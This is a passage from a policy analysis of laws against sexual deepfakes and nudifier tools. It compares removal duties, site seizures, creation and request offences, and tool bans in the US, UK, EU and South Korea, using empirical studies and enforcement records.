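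A creator's motive affects how visible he has to be. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro list money, curiosity, power, revenge and a wish to demean or silence victims among the motives researchers have documented. A seller has to advertise and take payment, so police can pose as customers or trace the payment. A man who wants revenge usually wants the woman or her friends to see the image, and she may guess who sent it. A curious man who makes an image at home does not have to contact anybody.

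Motive also affects how much the threat of punishment matters. Sellers can weigh their income against the risk, and may stop when the risk rises. Someone consumed by a grudge may not care. The curious man may be the easiest to deter, since he has the least to gain, but he is also the hardest to find. A creation offence probably deters him mainly by making clear that what he is about to do is a crime.

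The ten named users who drew the most responses wrote about two thirds of the forum's non-anonymous posts, so arresting prolific posters could remove a lot of material, even if it deterred nobody else. Such arrests would do less for women whose images are made by people they know. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sampled 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan request board and found that 86.1 percent asked for sexual deepfakes. Most of those requests seemed to target private individuals such as wives, co-workers and classmates.

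### Should asking and teaching be crimes?

In England and Wales, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it a crime to request a sexual deepfake of an adult without that person's consent, even if nobody makes the image. The offence covers requests posted to nobody in particular, as well as accepting an offer to make such an image. It applies wherever in the world the person asked is, so a man in Leeds who orders a deepfake from a seller in another country commits the offence.

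An offence of requesting images works best when police catch a seller and find the orders. South Korean police arrested 112 customers of one seller this way, and a requesting offence would fit what those customers did more closely than a possession offence. On an anonymous forum, police would still have to identify the user, as they would for a creation offence. If only one request in 250 there produces an image, punishing requesters would also prevent few images directly. It might prevent more on the other 4chan board, where some threads have dozens of replies with pictures.

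Medeiros and colleagues argue that the law should also cover educators, because a few of them help many others. The argument has some merit, since a single guide can contribute to harm against people its author has never heard of. One user told another that a guide written for making images of celebrities worked equally well for women they knew. But anonymous users wrote 90 percent of educators' posts, copies of a guide can remain available after its author is arrested, and people can use nudifiers without instruction.

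An offence of teaching people to make such images would have to distinguish these guides from ordinary tutorials on image models, which involve many of the same steps. Requiring proof that the author meant readers to make sexual images of real people without their consent would protect most lawful teachers. England and Wales may not need a new offence, because someone who teaches others to make sexual deepfakes, intending them to do it, may already be liable under the general offence of encouraging or assisting a crime. Section 138 excludes requesting a deepfake from that general offence, but not creating one. In the United States, a ban on instructions would raise free-speech objections, especially if much of a guide is just as useful for making lawful pictures.

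The evidence favours making it an offence for customers to request images from sellers. For educators, it supports closer study more than a new crime, because data on 40 people from one thread are weak evidence of what would happen if the teaching stopped.

### When the creator is a classmate

Many creators are children. In 83 of the 123 cases that Jiji Press reports from Japan, the suspects attended the same school as the victim. Of the victims, 79 were junior high school students. Medeiros and colleagues cite a worldwide count of nearly 90 schools and at least 600 victims since 2023. That count must be far too low, because South Korea's education ministry alone had counted 617 victims in schools by September 2024.

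A pupil who passes a fake around a class is much easier to identify than an anonymous man on a forum. Deterrence is more likely to fail because the pupil doesn't think about punishment, or because a victim who reports the image can't expect the school to act. The Florida research on young offenders suggests that longer sentences would do little to deter pupils. A prompt response from the school could frighten them more, and would not leave a 14-year-old with a criminal record.

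Schools also have weaknesses. They may want to protect their reputation, and they cannot search a phone as police can or order anyone outside the school to delete a copy. A lesson is also not enough for a pupil who extorts money or keeps targeting the same girl after a warning. It makes sense to keep the criminal law available for such cases and let schools handle most first incidents, as long as the victim can still go to the police.

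Lessons could help pupils who do not realise that making a fake is a crime, or who think of it as a joke. But no published trial appears to have tested whether such lessons reduce the number of deepfakes pupils make. An education ministry could test this by introducing the lessons first in a randomly chosen half of its schools, then anonymously surveying pupils in all of them about whether they had made, received or forwarded a fake.

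## What do removal duties and site closures achieve?

A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself online may never learn who made it. She can still ask the platform to take it down, and the authorities can close a site full of such images without knowing who posted them. Both measures act on distributors and can reduce how long an image stays up and how many people see it, provided it does not reappear elsewhere.

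### From a request to a penalty

The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act has applied since 19 May 2026, a year after the act became law. According to business guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it covers websites, apps and online services that mainly carry users' own content, and those that regularly publish or host nonconsensual intimate images. Broadband and email providers are exempt, according to a law firm's alert, *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. Services that mostly publish material they have selected themselves are also exempt.

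The procedure has five steps:

1. The platform posts a clear notice, in plain language, of how to request removal. The FTC advises platforms to make this easy for people without an account too.
2. The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, sends a request. The National Law Review lists what it must contain, including enough contact information for the platform to reply and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual. It also needs a signature and enough detail to locate the image.
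3. The platform has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image. In that time it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.
4. If the platform fails to act, the person can complain to the FTC through a dedicated website.
5. The FTC can investigate and seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation.

The third step depends largely on hashing, in which software turns an image into a short code and compares it with the codes of other files. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) describes StopNCII, a service run by a British charity. The service creates the code on the victim's device and sends only the code to participating platforms, so she does not have to show them the image. Platforms choose whether to take part, and an altered version of an image may need its own code.

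This is a bigger problem with sexual deepfakes than with leaked photographs. Someone who has a woman's photo can generate a new fake of her every day, and none will be an identical copy of the last. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI CSAM and nudifiers, warns in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that victims may struggle to keep up, because they or their agents have to request each removal.

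### Britain's wider duty

Britain's Online Safety Act requires providers to assess and reduce the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal content on their services, even before anyone complains. They must review the assessment at least once a year and before any significant change to the service. *Digital regulation* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that the regulator, Ofcom, ordered 30 providers to hand over their assessments for 43 services by 31 July 2026.

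The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a duty like the American one. Services that carry users' content will have to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, as Osborne Clarke explains. Executives could personally face a fine or prison if Ofcom orders their company to remove such images and they fail to do so without a reasonable excuse, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The UK government also wants a single report to get an image removed from several platforms at once, with later uploads deleted automatically.

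| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | A valid request | Nothing for the general duty; a report for the 48-hour duty |
| Copies | Known identical copies on the same platform | The government plans removal across platforms |
| Regulator | FTC | Ofcom |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, or blocking in the UK |

The American penalty grows with the number of violations, while the maximum British penalty depends on the company's revenue. For a platform with $1 billion in qualifying revenue, the British maximum of 10 percent is $100 million. The FTC would have to prove about 1,900 violations to reach that amount. The British system also lets a regulator act against a badly designed service without collecting individual complaints. But a provider can produce a good risk assessment while its moderators miss most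 of the images.

### The first six months of enforcement

The week before the American deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty (listed in FTC, 2026). The FTC also warned 12 companies offering nudifiers that they appeared to be breaking the act because they gave victims no way to request removal. The FTC's template for those warnings refers to "potential violations", so they were not findings of guilt.

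A removal duty is poorly suited to stopping a nudifier, because the owner could comply with this part of the law by adding a form and deleting the images people report, while continuing to sell new ones. Harlan and colleagues also think it is unclear whether the act covers AI companies that build such tools but do not host users' content. The FTC might therefore have to prove that some of the 12 are covered.

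By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the FTC had sued or fined a platform under the removal duty. The agency said in May that it was already investigating violations (*TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026), and it was still inviting complaints in September (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Six months is not long for a federal investigation. But CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* reports that experts doubted the agency's resources and priorities from the start, and Pfefferkorn expected it to go easier on platforms close to the Trump administration.

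Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has fined 4chan under the Online Safety Act, and 4chan has brought a legal challenge to the fine, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note in their study. Ofcom may find it hard to collect money from an American website that disputes its jurisdiction, but it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

The law's clearest effect so far is that people can usually find somewhere to report deepfake nudes. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, every company except Apple had some way to report these images, though some forms were hard to find and Bluesky's appeared to require an account. Meta said it had already been complying for several months.

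A reporting form helps only if the platform acts on the reports, and before the law, platforms often did not. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, which found that more than half of those who reported intimate image abuse got no response from the platform. According to Indicator, X failed to remove the deepfake nudes that researchers reported in a 2024 test.

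Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven large services. None gave a clear timeline for a decision or a way to ask follow-up questions. TikTok and X said they would hide a reported post from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else during the review. This is almost useless to a woman worried about what her colleagues can see. A 48-hour limit should help her considerably if platforms keep to it, and repeating the 2024 test would be a simple way to check whether X does.

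No platform appears to have published how many images it has removed under the act, which does not require companies to report this. Pfefferkorn has asked platforms to publish how many requests they receive, what share they reject, how long removal takes on average and how many removals they later reverse. Britain may get better figures, because the Online Safety Act will require certain services to publish annual reports on matters that Ofcom chooses.

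### Removing too much

The number of reversals matters because the American act gives platforms a strong reason to remove whatever anyone reports. Suppose a post earns a platform one cent. Deleting it is cheaper than leaving it up if leaving it up carries more than about a one in five million chance of a $53,088 penalty. Paying someone to examine it properly would also cost far more than a cent. The act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, as the National Law Review notes, so deleting a lawful post by mistake costs them little.

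This is a concrete example of Hamdani's worry about internet providers. Pfefferkorn describes the likely result as "shoot first, ask questions never". The act does not penalise false requests or require platforms to let users appeal. A woman who sells sexual pictures of herself could lose the contents of her account because a hostile former partner reported them in her name, and the act would not entitle her to have them restored. Pfefferkorn also fears false reports against trans people and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

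Some supporters of victims share these concerns. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs an American helpline for people whose intimate images have been shared, called the removal provisions "highly susceptible to abuse", according to Harlan and colleagues. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* adds that false requests could damage the law's credibility as a remedy for real victims.

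So far these are predictions, and none of the critics documents a wrongful removal under the act, although most wrote within weeks of the deadline. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, since platforms publish no figures and users may not know why a post has disappeared. Congress could reduce the risk without giving up much. It could require platforms to offer an appeal but let them keep the image down while they decide it, so a genuine victim would lose nothing during the wait.

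The removal duty may have no effect on the worst sites, because an anonymous operator in a country that ignores American regulators faces almost no chance of a penalty and may earn all his income from these images. Authorities have tried to close such sites instead.

### The closures of 2026

In June 2026, the US Justice Department and Homeland Security Investigations seized two domains that published sexual deepfakes of famous women. The TAKE IT DOWN Act allows the government to confiscate property used to violate it, and prosecutors said this was the first time they had seized a domain under the Act. Visitors now see a law enforcement notice. The investigation began with Italian police, who shared their evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, the treaty on electronic evidence that South Korea has not joined. French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice, whom they accuse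 of helping to run one of the sites.

French investigators estimated that the site held about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, and had 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

On 14 September, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized 12 more sites, with images of about 1,200 people. His office believes this was the largest seizure of its kind. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that Bragg relied on a 2023 New York law against sexual deepfakes and said his office could act against any site accessible from Manhattan. That covers most of the internet, but the power to seize a domain still depends on whether the company that registered it cooperates or where that company is located.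 Bragg would not say whether arrests or charges would follow. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that he promised to watch for attempts to revive the sites at new addresses.

South Korea's media regulator blocked 64 overseas sites that use AI to make sexual deepfakes. The available account, a machine-written summary in the OECD's *South Korea Blocks 64 AI Deepfake Porn Sites for Rights Violations*, gives little detail. People could use these sites to make images as well as share them, and Greig reports the same of the 12 sites seized in New York.

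Blocking a site leaves it online for people in other countries. Seizing its domain removes its address everywhere, but the files may remain on a server, and whoever controls them can republish them under another name. Seizing the server removes one copy of the collection, and arresting the administrator may remove the person who would rebuild it. The June operation combined a seizure with an arrest, so its effects are more likely to last than those of a seizure alone.

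Nobody appears to have published traffic figures from before and after any of the three operations, so their effects can only be inferred from the earlier piracy research. Blocking a single major piracy site in Britain mostly sent its users elsewhere, while blocking dozens together reduced piracy. Acting against 12 or 64 sites at once is more like the second case, if those sites accounted for much of the traffic. South Korea's 64 sites are equal in number to about a third of the 181 nudifier sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found, but the two lists may barely overlap, and 64 small sites could matter less than one large one.

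A proper study would follow the same internet users before and after a closure, as researchers did with the Brazilian piracy site. The best available evidence on sexual deepfakes is instead Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of posts, which covers the loss of a site called MrDeepfakes.

### After MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes and ordering new ones. It shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had ended its service permanently. Journalists from Canada, Germany and the investigative group Bellingcat had been looking into the people behind it. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and President Trump had already indicated before the vote that he would sign it. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the closure.

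Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as one event. Besides 4chan, they studied two pornography sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They counted a contributor to either site as newly active if that person had not posted in the previous two months.

The synthetic control is a weighted mix of ordinary pornography sections, used to estimate how many posts the deepfake section would have had without the vote (the counterfactual). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deepfake section averages 1,000 posts a week before the vote, and that a mix of 60 percent of one ordinary section and 40 percent of another has the same average and follows the same ups and downs. After the vote, the mix rises to 1,100 posts a week, which becomes the counterfactual. If the deepfake section rises to 1,800, the method estimates that the vote added 700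 posts a week.

Such a gap could also arise by chance. To check, the researchers treated each ordinary section in turn as if it were the one affected, built a mix for it, and measured how much worse the fit became after the vote. On Website A, the fit worsened more for the deepfake section than for any of the other 26 sections they could compare. If nothing unusual had happened to the deepfake section, it would have had a one in 27 chance of ranking first. This probability, 0.037, is the permutation p-value, and a low value means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

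| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
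| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The increase equals roughly half of average weekly posts in Website A's deepfake section, a third on the 4chan board, and about a ninth in Website B's AI category.

The 4chan result is less certain than its size suggests. With only ten sections to compare, the p-value can't be lower than 0.1 however big the effect is, and the usual threshold is 0.05. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro still call the result significant because no result could have ranked higher, which seems generous.

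Website B provides the weakest evidence about sexual deepfakes. Its users label their own posts, so some may have switched from "celebrities" to "AI-generated" when AI tools became popular, or avoided labels that might attract attention. The researchers acknowledge this problem. The AI label can also cover pictures of people who do not exist. The categories for fakes and celebrities, which are more likely to involve real people, showed no significant change.

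### Testing the result

Because the rise on Website A began six weeks before the vote, the researchers repeated the analysis starting from 16 March, the deadline for platforms to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, at 762.7 posts a week, but the break from the earlier trend was much sharper. The measure of how much the fit worsened rose from 79.1 to 634.9.

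The House vote seems unlikely to have started the rise in posting. Users may have been reacting early to the American bill or the British deadline, but neither is an obvious reason to post more. A new image generator or a popular thread could also have started the rise.

4chan had a different problem: an incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, and the vote came three days after it returned. Because all the boards were down, the comparison allows for part of the disruption, but people with requests may have come back faster than people who post ordinary pictures. A backlog of requests might explain a busy fortnight, but it is a less plausible explanation for a rise that continued for months.

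The study also cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of the shutdown. In another invented example, fear of the law might have cut posts on Website A by 200 a week while the loss of MrDeepfakes added 937. Posts would then rise by 737 a week even though the law had deterred some. The law could equally have had no effect. At several points the paper attributes the increases to the act's passage, which this design cannot establish.

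Most of the rise was probably growth rather than users moving from MrDeepfakes. The researchers give that site's lifetime total as 48,734 posts over about seven years, or around 130 a week, and Website A's weekly posts alone rose by more than five times that number. Displacement could explain more of the rise if MrDeepfakes was much busier near its end, if a post there represented more work than a forum post, or if some people who had only watched started posting. The study is therefore better evidence that the supply of images survived the closure than that the same people moved to other sites.

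The researchers also did not measure viewing. A closure could scatter an audience of millions and still increase the number of posts, because people open new threads and repost old material in several places. For someone worried about being recognised, the size of the audience may matter more than the number of posts. Pfefferkorn notes that victims fear the images will come up whenever anyone looks up their name. Closing a well-known, searchable collection might relieve some of that fear even if obscure forums grew.

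The study shows that the loss of a leading site, together with the announcement of a federal law, did not produce a lasting fall in posting on any of the three sites. It provides much less evidence about the effect of an enforced removal duty, because the data stop on 30 September 2025, nearly eight months before platforms had to comply with the American duty or face a penalty for ignoring a victim's request.

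### What an enforced duty could do on these sites

Of the three sites the researchers described, Website A offered no formal way to request removal and, as far as they could tell, did not honour such requests. Its records pointed to Belize, and it used several registrars and a changing set of suppliers. The threat of a US fine for breaching the removal duty is unlikely to have much effect on this site.

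Website B seemed to respond to removal requests. It had a contact address for them and kept a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it had agreed not to host. A deadline could make a site like this remove material faster, and a letter from the FTC might persuade it to comply.

4chan tells users how to file a request under the act, but its posts usually disappear within days. By the time a woman has found the image and the 48 hours have passed, the post may be gone, and people who wanted the picture will have saved it. Independent archives also keep old 4chan threads, which is how the researchers studied them. She might have to send a separate request to each archive.

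The duty should therefore help most on large, identifiable platforms with staff and income to lose, such as Instagram or Reddit, where a victim's friends and employers are also likely to see an image. The duty should help least on the dedicated forums where people make images to order. An evaluation would miss most of the benefit if it covered only those forums, and would overstate the law's effectiveness if it covered only the large platforms.

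### The American laws on sex trafficking

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their results with the aftermath of FOSTA and SESTA, two linked US bills from 2018 that made it easier to prosecute and sue websites for helping sex traffickers. Two large sites that carried ads for commercial sex had stopped operating within two weeks of Congress passing the bills. Zeng, Danaher and Smith, two of whom had also worked on the French piracy study, studied the consequences in a 2022 paper.

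As Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarise it, the paper found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, offshore sites beyond the reach of American law had significantly more advertisements and visitors.

The two cases are closely alike in that a law came at almost the same time as the loss of leading sites, which makes their effects hard to separate, and activity later grew on other sites. The sex-trafficking study examines violence as well as online activity, so it comes closer to measuring whether anyone was safer. The arrest figures are less useful because, like South Korea's, they also depend on police effort.

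The outcome may be different for sexual deepfakes. Someone selling sex needs to reach customers in a particular city and may lose rent money if an advertisement disappears, so they have a strong incentive to find another site quickly. Many people who post deepfakes earn nothing from them, and some may not bother to move. But those who do can use a forum in any country, because they do not need to reach anyone nearby.

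Research on other closures is mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite some studies in which extremist forums and criminal markets recovered or moved elsewhere, and others in which a ban reduced activity and abusive language on the platform that imposed it. MrDeepfakes is one of the discouraging cases, since it opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

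## Can a tool be banned for what it is made to do?

When MrDeepfakes closed, its users still had the software that made the images. A law against the software could prevent images from being made, without police having to find each creator. But a program that removes a colleague's clothes from a photo works in much the same way as one that changes the colour of her coat, so a legislature has to define which programs the law covers.

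Legislatures have used four tests. They look at what the maker intended, what purpose the design serves, what the tool does in practice, or whether it has reasonable safeguards. Three invented tools show how much depends on the choice:

- A nudifier site advertises that it can undress anyone, and asks customers to tick a box saying that the person in the photo agreed.
- A photo editor, sold for touching up holiday pictures, can replace clothing. Its filter lets through three in ten requests for nudity.
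- An add-on file, which a fan trained on 40 ordinary photos of an actress, lets an open-weight model draw her face. The file contains nothing sexual, but the model can already produce nudes.

### What the maker meant

England and Wales have separate offences for tools that make images of adults and tools that make images of children. The adult offence, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026), took effect on 29 June 2026. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", and carries up to three years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service.

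Prosecutors need only show that "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider that the maker produced or supplied the thing for that use. They do not have to prove what the maker was thinking, so the nudifier's owner could not avoid conviction by telling a jury that the site was meant for art students.

The offence covers generators of intimate images in general, and consent matters only as a defence. The maker must prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the consent of the person shown. A company that let adults make nude pictures of themselves could use this defence if it reliably checked their identities. A tick-box probably would not be enough, because a customer who lacks consent can tick it too.

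The offence in *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) covers anything "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. Possessing such a tool is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. People have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the tool was, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The offence applies throughout the United Kingdom, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, but as of July 2026 it had no start date.

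The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act is narrower. According to Mai and colleagues, it bans developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing AI CSAM or sexual deepfakes. Because the intent must be "sole," the obvious defense for the nudifier's owner is that the site also does something else.

Tennessee's HB 769 punishes people who knowingly make, distribute or possess tools "designed for the purpose of creating CSAM", in Mai and colleagues' summary. They group it with the intent-based laws, but a tool's design can be easier to prove than a person's state of mind. A menu of sexual poses, for example, is visible to anyone who opens the site.

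None of these laws is likely to cover the photo editor, because its maker sells it for retouching. Whether they cover the add-on file depends on where the fan posts it. A reasonable person would probably see nothing wrong with the file on a page of film posters, but might well conclude that it is meant to help make fake nudes if the fan posts it on a forum for them.

### What the tool does

Minnesota's HF 1606 applies regardless of a tool's purpose. People who own or control a website, program or other service may not let users nudify an image of an identifiable person, do it for them, or advertise that the service can do it. The photo editor's owner would violate this rule each time the filter failed, even if the owner never advertised that use.

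Such a rule could affect many services. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which 70 percent of 155 face-swap services put a face into a nude image when asked. Some may exist for that purpose, but others may just have poor filters.

Minnesota exempts services that require the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill by a human creator". This protects the maker of an ordinary drawing program, in which someone would have to paint the nude body by hand. The exemption's effect on the add-on file is less clear. A user has to install a model and load the file, which may count as substantial technical skill today but not once an installer does both in one click.

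Under a function test, prosecutors don't have to argue about motives, but developers have more trouble applying it. The same feature that fills in the background when someone removes a stranger from a beach photo can also replace clothes with a naked body. Mai and colleagues report that combining such operations can even restore a model's ability to generate nudity after developers thought they had removed it. A developer who checks each feature separately could therefore miss what the features can do together.

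### What the maker failed to prevent

Safeguard tests count a developer's efforts to prevent misuse in its favor. Arkansas's HB 1529 lets the attorney general sue after misuse if a company had no reasonable safeguards, so a court would have to decide whether a filter that misses three requests in ten is reasonable.

The EU uses both an intent test and a safeguard test, and can act before anyone is harmed. In March 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, as a direct result of the Grok scandal, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The Parliament later approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply (European Parliament's *AI Act*).

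The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers systems that make realistic images, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. A new paragraph, 1a, then limits the ban on putting such systems on the market to two situations:

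- Making the material is the system's "intended purpose".
- Making it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

According to the regulation's introductory notes, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking outputs and responding to reports. "Sufficiently reduce" allows for some failures, so whether the photo editor's safeguards are adequate would depend partly on how well its rivals' safeguards work. If rivals' filters missed one request in a hundred, the editor's maker would have trouble defending a miss rate of three in ten.

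Even a service built to make nude images can stay lawful in the EU if it can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The ban also does not cover cartoons, pictures of invented adults, medical uses, clothes-fitting apps that expose nothing, or edits to an existing intimate picture that do not make it more revealing.

The ban applies to AI systems, and the add-on file may not be one because it works only inside somebody else's model. A person who combined the file with a model on a website would be offering a system. Under the regulation, the corrections expected of a developer also depend on how the developer released the system, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

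In October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues called in *Targeted and Ignored* for the ban to cover "gateway" sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They had searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 politicians on gateway pages, which put links to AI generation tools beside a named person's portrait or biography. Such a page can send a customer to a nudifier with a victim already in mind. A ban on AI systems may miss these pages because they generate nothing themselves.

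The regulation also forbids using an AI system to make the banned material. However, the AI Act exempts individuals whose use of AI is purely personal and non-professional, so the man who makes a fake nude of a former colleague at home is left to national criminal law.

| Law | Nudifier | Photo editor with weak filters | Add-on file for a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, adults | Yes, unless it took all reasonable steps to ensure consent | Unlikely | Depends on how and where the maker supplies it |
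| England and Wales, children | Only if made or adapted for images of children | Unlikely | No, unless made or adapted for abuse images |
| Texas | Yes, if that is its sole purpose | No | Unlikely |
| Tennessee | Only if designed for CSAM | No | No |
| Minnesota | Yes | Yes, if users can nudify people without much skill | Unclear |
| Arkansas | Yes, after someone has used it | Yes, after misuse, if its safeguards are not reasonable | Unclear |
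| EU | Yes, unless it can show consent | Yes, if nudity is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Unclear |

The laws in the table do not all agree on any one tool. They come closest to agreeing on the nudifier, and those that do not cover it mostly leave it out because they concern only children. Intent tests are enough to reach a business that advertises abuse. Only Minnesota, Arkansas and the EU restrict the editor much, and none of the laws clearly addresses a file that becomes harmful when combined with something else.

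### The first days of the European ban

A company that breaks the EU ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For small firms the AI Act applies the lower of the two limits, so a nudifier company with annual sales of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000. Its owner may worry more about an order to take the system off the market than about the fine.

National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The AI Office has sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the Commission handles those built into very large platforms and search engines. A typical nudifier is a small site running somebody else's model, so a national authority will usually be responsible for it. Some countries were barely ready when the ban began. Austria had not named an authority, according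 to a press release from the country's Green party, Grüne (2026). Ireland's AI office was five months old.

The Commission began with larger companies. On 2 December it sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they do to stop nudifiers from spreading through their services (European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). It made those requests under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The Commission also offers a complaint tool for cases within the AI Office's remit, and individuals can go to court. It published draft guidelines on the ban on 2 December too and will take comments until 8 January 2027, so companies must comply before the guidelines are final.

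Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudifiers were still accessible from Germany and Italy that morning. The tenth, a site governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without cameras.

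One day is too short to judge a ban, but traffic from October provides a baseline. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU that month, out of more than 38 million worldwide. If every site blocked visitors from the EU, and nobody disguised their location, about five sixths of the traffic would remain. A later count should also include smaller sites that users might move to.

Mantzarlis also tested the safeguards of ten nudifiers with a realistic AI-made picture of a nonexistent person. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight started to undress the person and six delivered a nude image, all without payment. The test does not prove a breach of the EU ban, which protects only identifiable people. But the sites' main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent, and nothing in the test suggests that the sites would have been more likely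 to reject a photo of a real woman.

### Earlier cases against nudifiers

Some authorities have used existing laws against such tools. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 heavily visited nudifier sites, relying partly on California's law against unfair business practices. By June 2025, Chiu's office said that ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. One company had agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent court order barring it from running such sites.

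In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, formally warned a British company whose nudifiers were drawing about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company withdrew them from the country in November. That same month, Britain's Ofcom fined the operator of another nudifier £50,000 for not checking that its visitors were adults. An age check keeps children off the site but doesn't protect the women whose photos adults upload.

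In June 2025, Meta sued a Hong Kong company to stop it from advertising nudifiers on Facebook and Instagram. A year and a half later, Mantzarlis still found ads on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten leading sites, so the lawsuit evidently did not keep all other advertisers away.

These cases show that some operators will pay or withdraw when an authority can identify them. They are much weaker evidence about the number of images made, because the official results count sites that closed or left a territory, not customers who stopped. An operator who blocks Australia can still serve everyone else. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 40.1 million monthly visitors after all four actions had begun, so the actions did not eliminate the market, though it might have been larger without them.

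Australia could push the British company out of Australia, but under the new English offence, a prosecutor in London could now charge a company that runs the same kind of service from Britain, along with any director who consented to it. The offence also covers British nationals and companies abroad. It is less useful against a foreign owner whom the police cannot identify or arrest.

### Proving what a model is for

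A nudifier's home page may be all the evidence a prosecutor needs to prove what the tool was made to do. Proving this is harder if police seize a laptop holding only an image model and an add-on file, with no prompts, pictures or messages. They can show that the software can make abuse images, but many general-purpose models can too. Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecution in England and Wales or the United States that had tested how to prove that such software was made for that purpose.

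To determine what a model was made to do, investigators would normally look at where the file circulated, how its maker advertised it, and the names of other files on the laptop. Without that evidence, they have to examine the model itself, and researchers are working on several ways to do so.

One method estimates whether a particular picture was part of the training data. A match with a known abuse image would be strong evidence of what the maker intended. The method is not yet generally reliable enough for courts, since even a small rate of false matches could lead to an innocent person being convicted. It works better on small add-on files, which have often memorized a few images almost exactly, but the investigator must already know which picture to look for.

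Another method tests add-ons without generating any images. Researchers feed random noise through a model with the add-on attached and record the model's internal activity. They then train a classifier to recognise the patterns typical of add-ons that specialise in AI CSAM. This could help a hosting site screen files before publishing them. But the classifier recognises a category of content, and a case about sexual deepfakes may depend on whether the file targets a particular woman.

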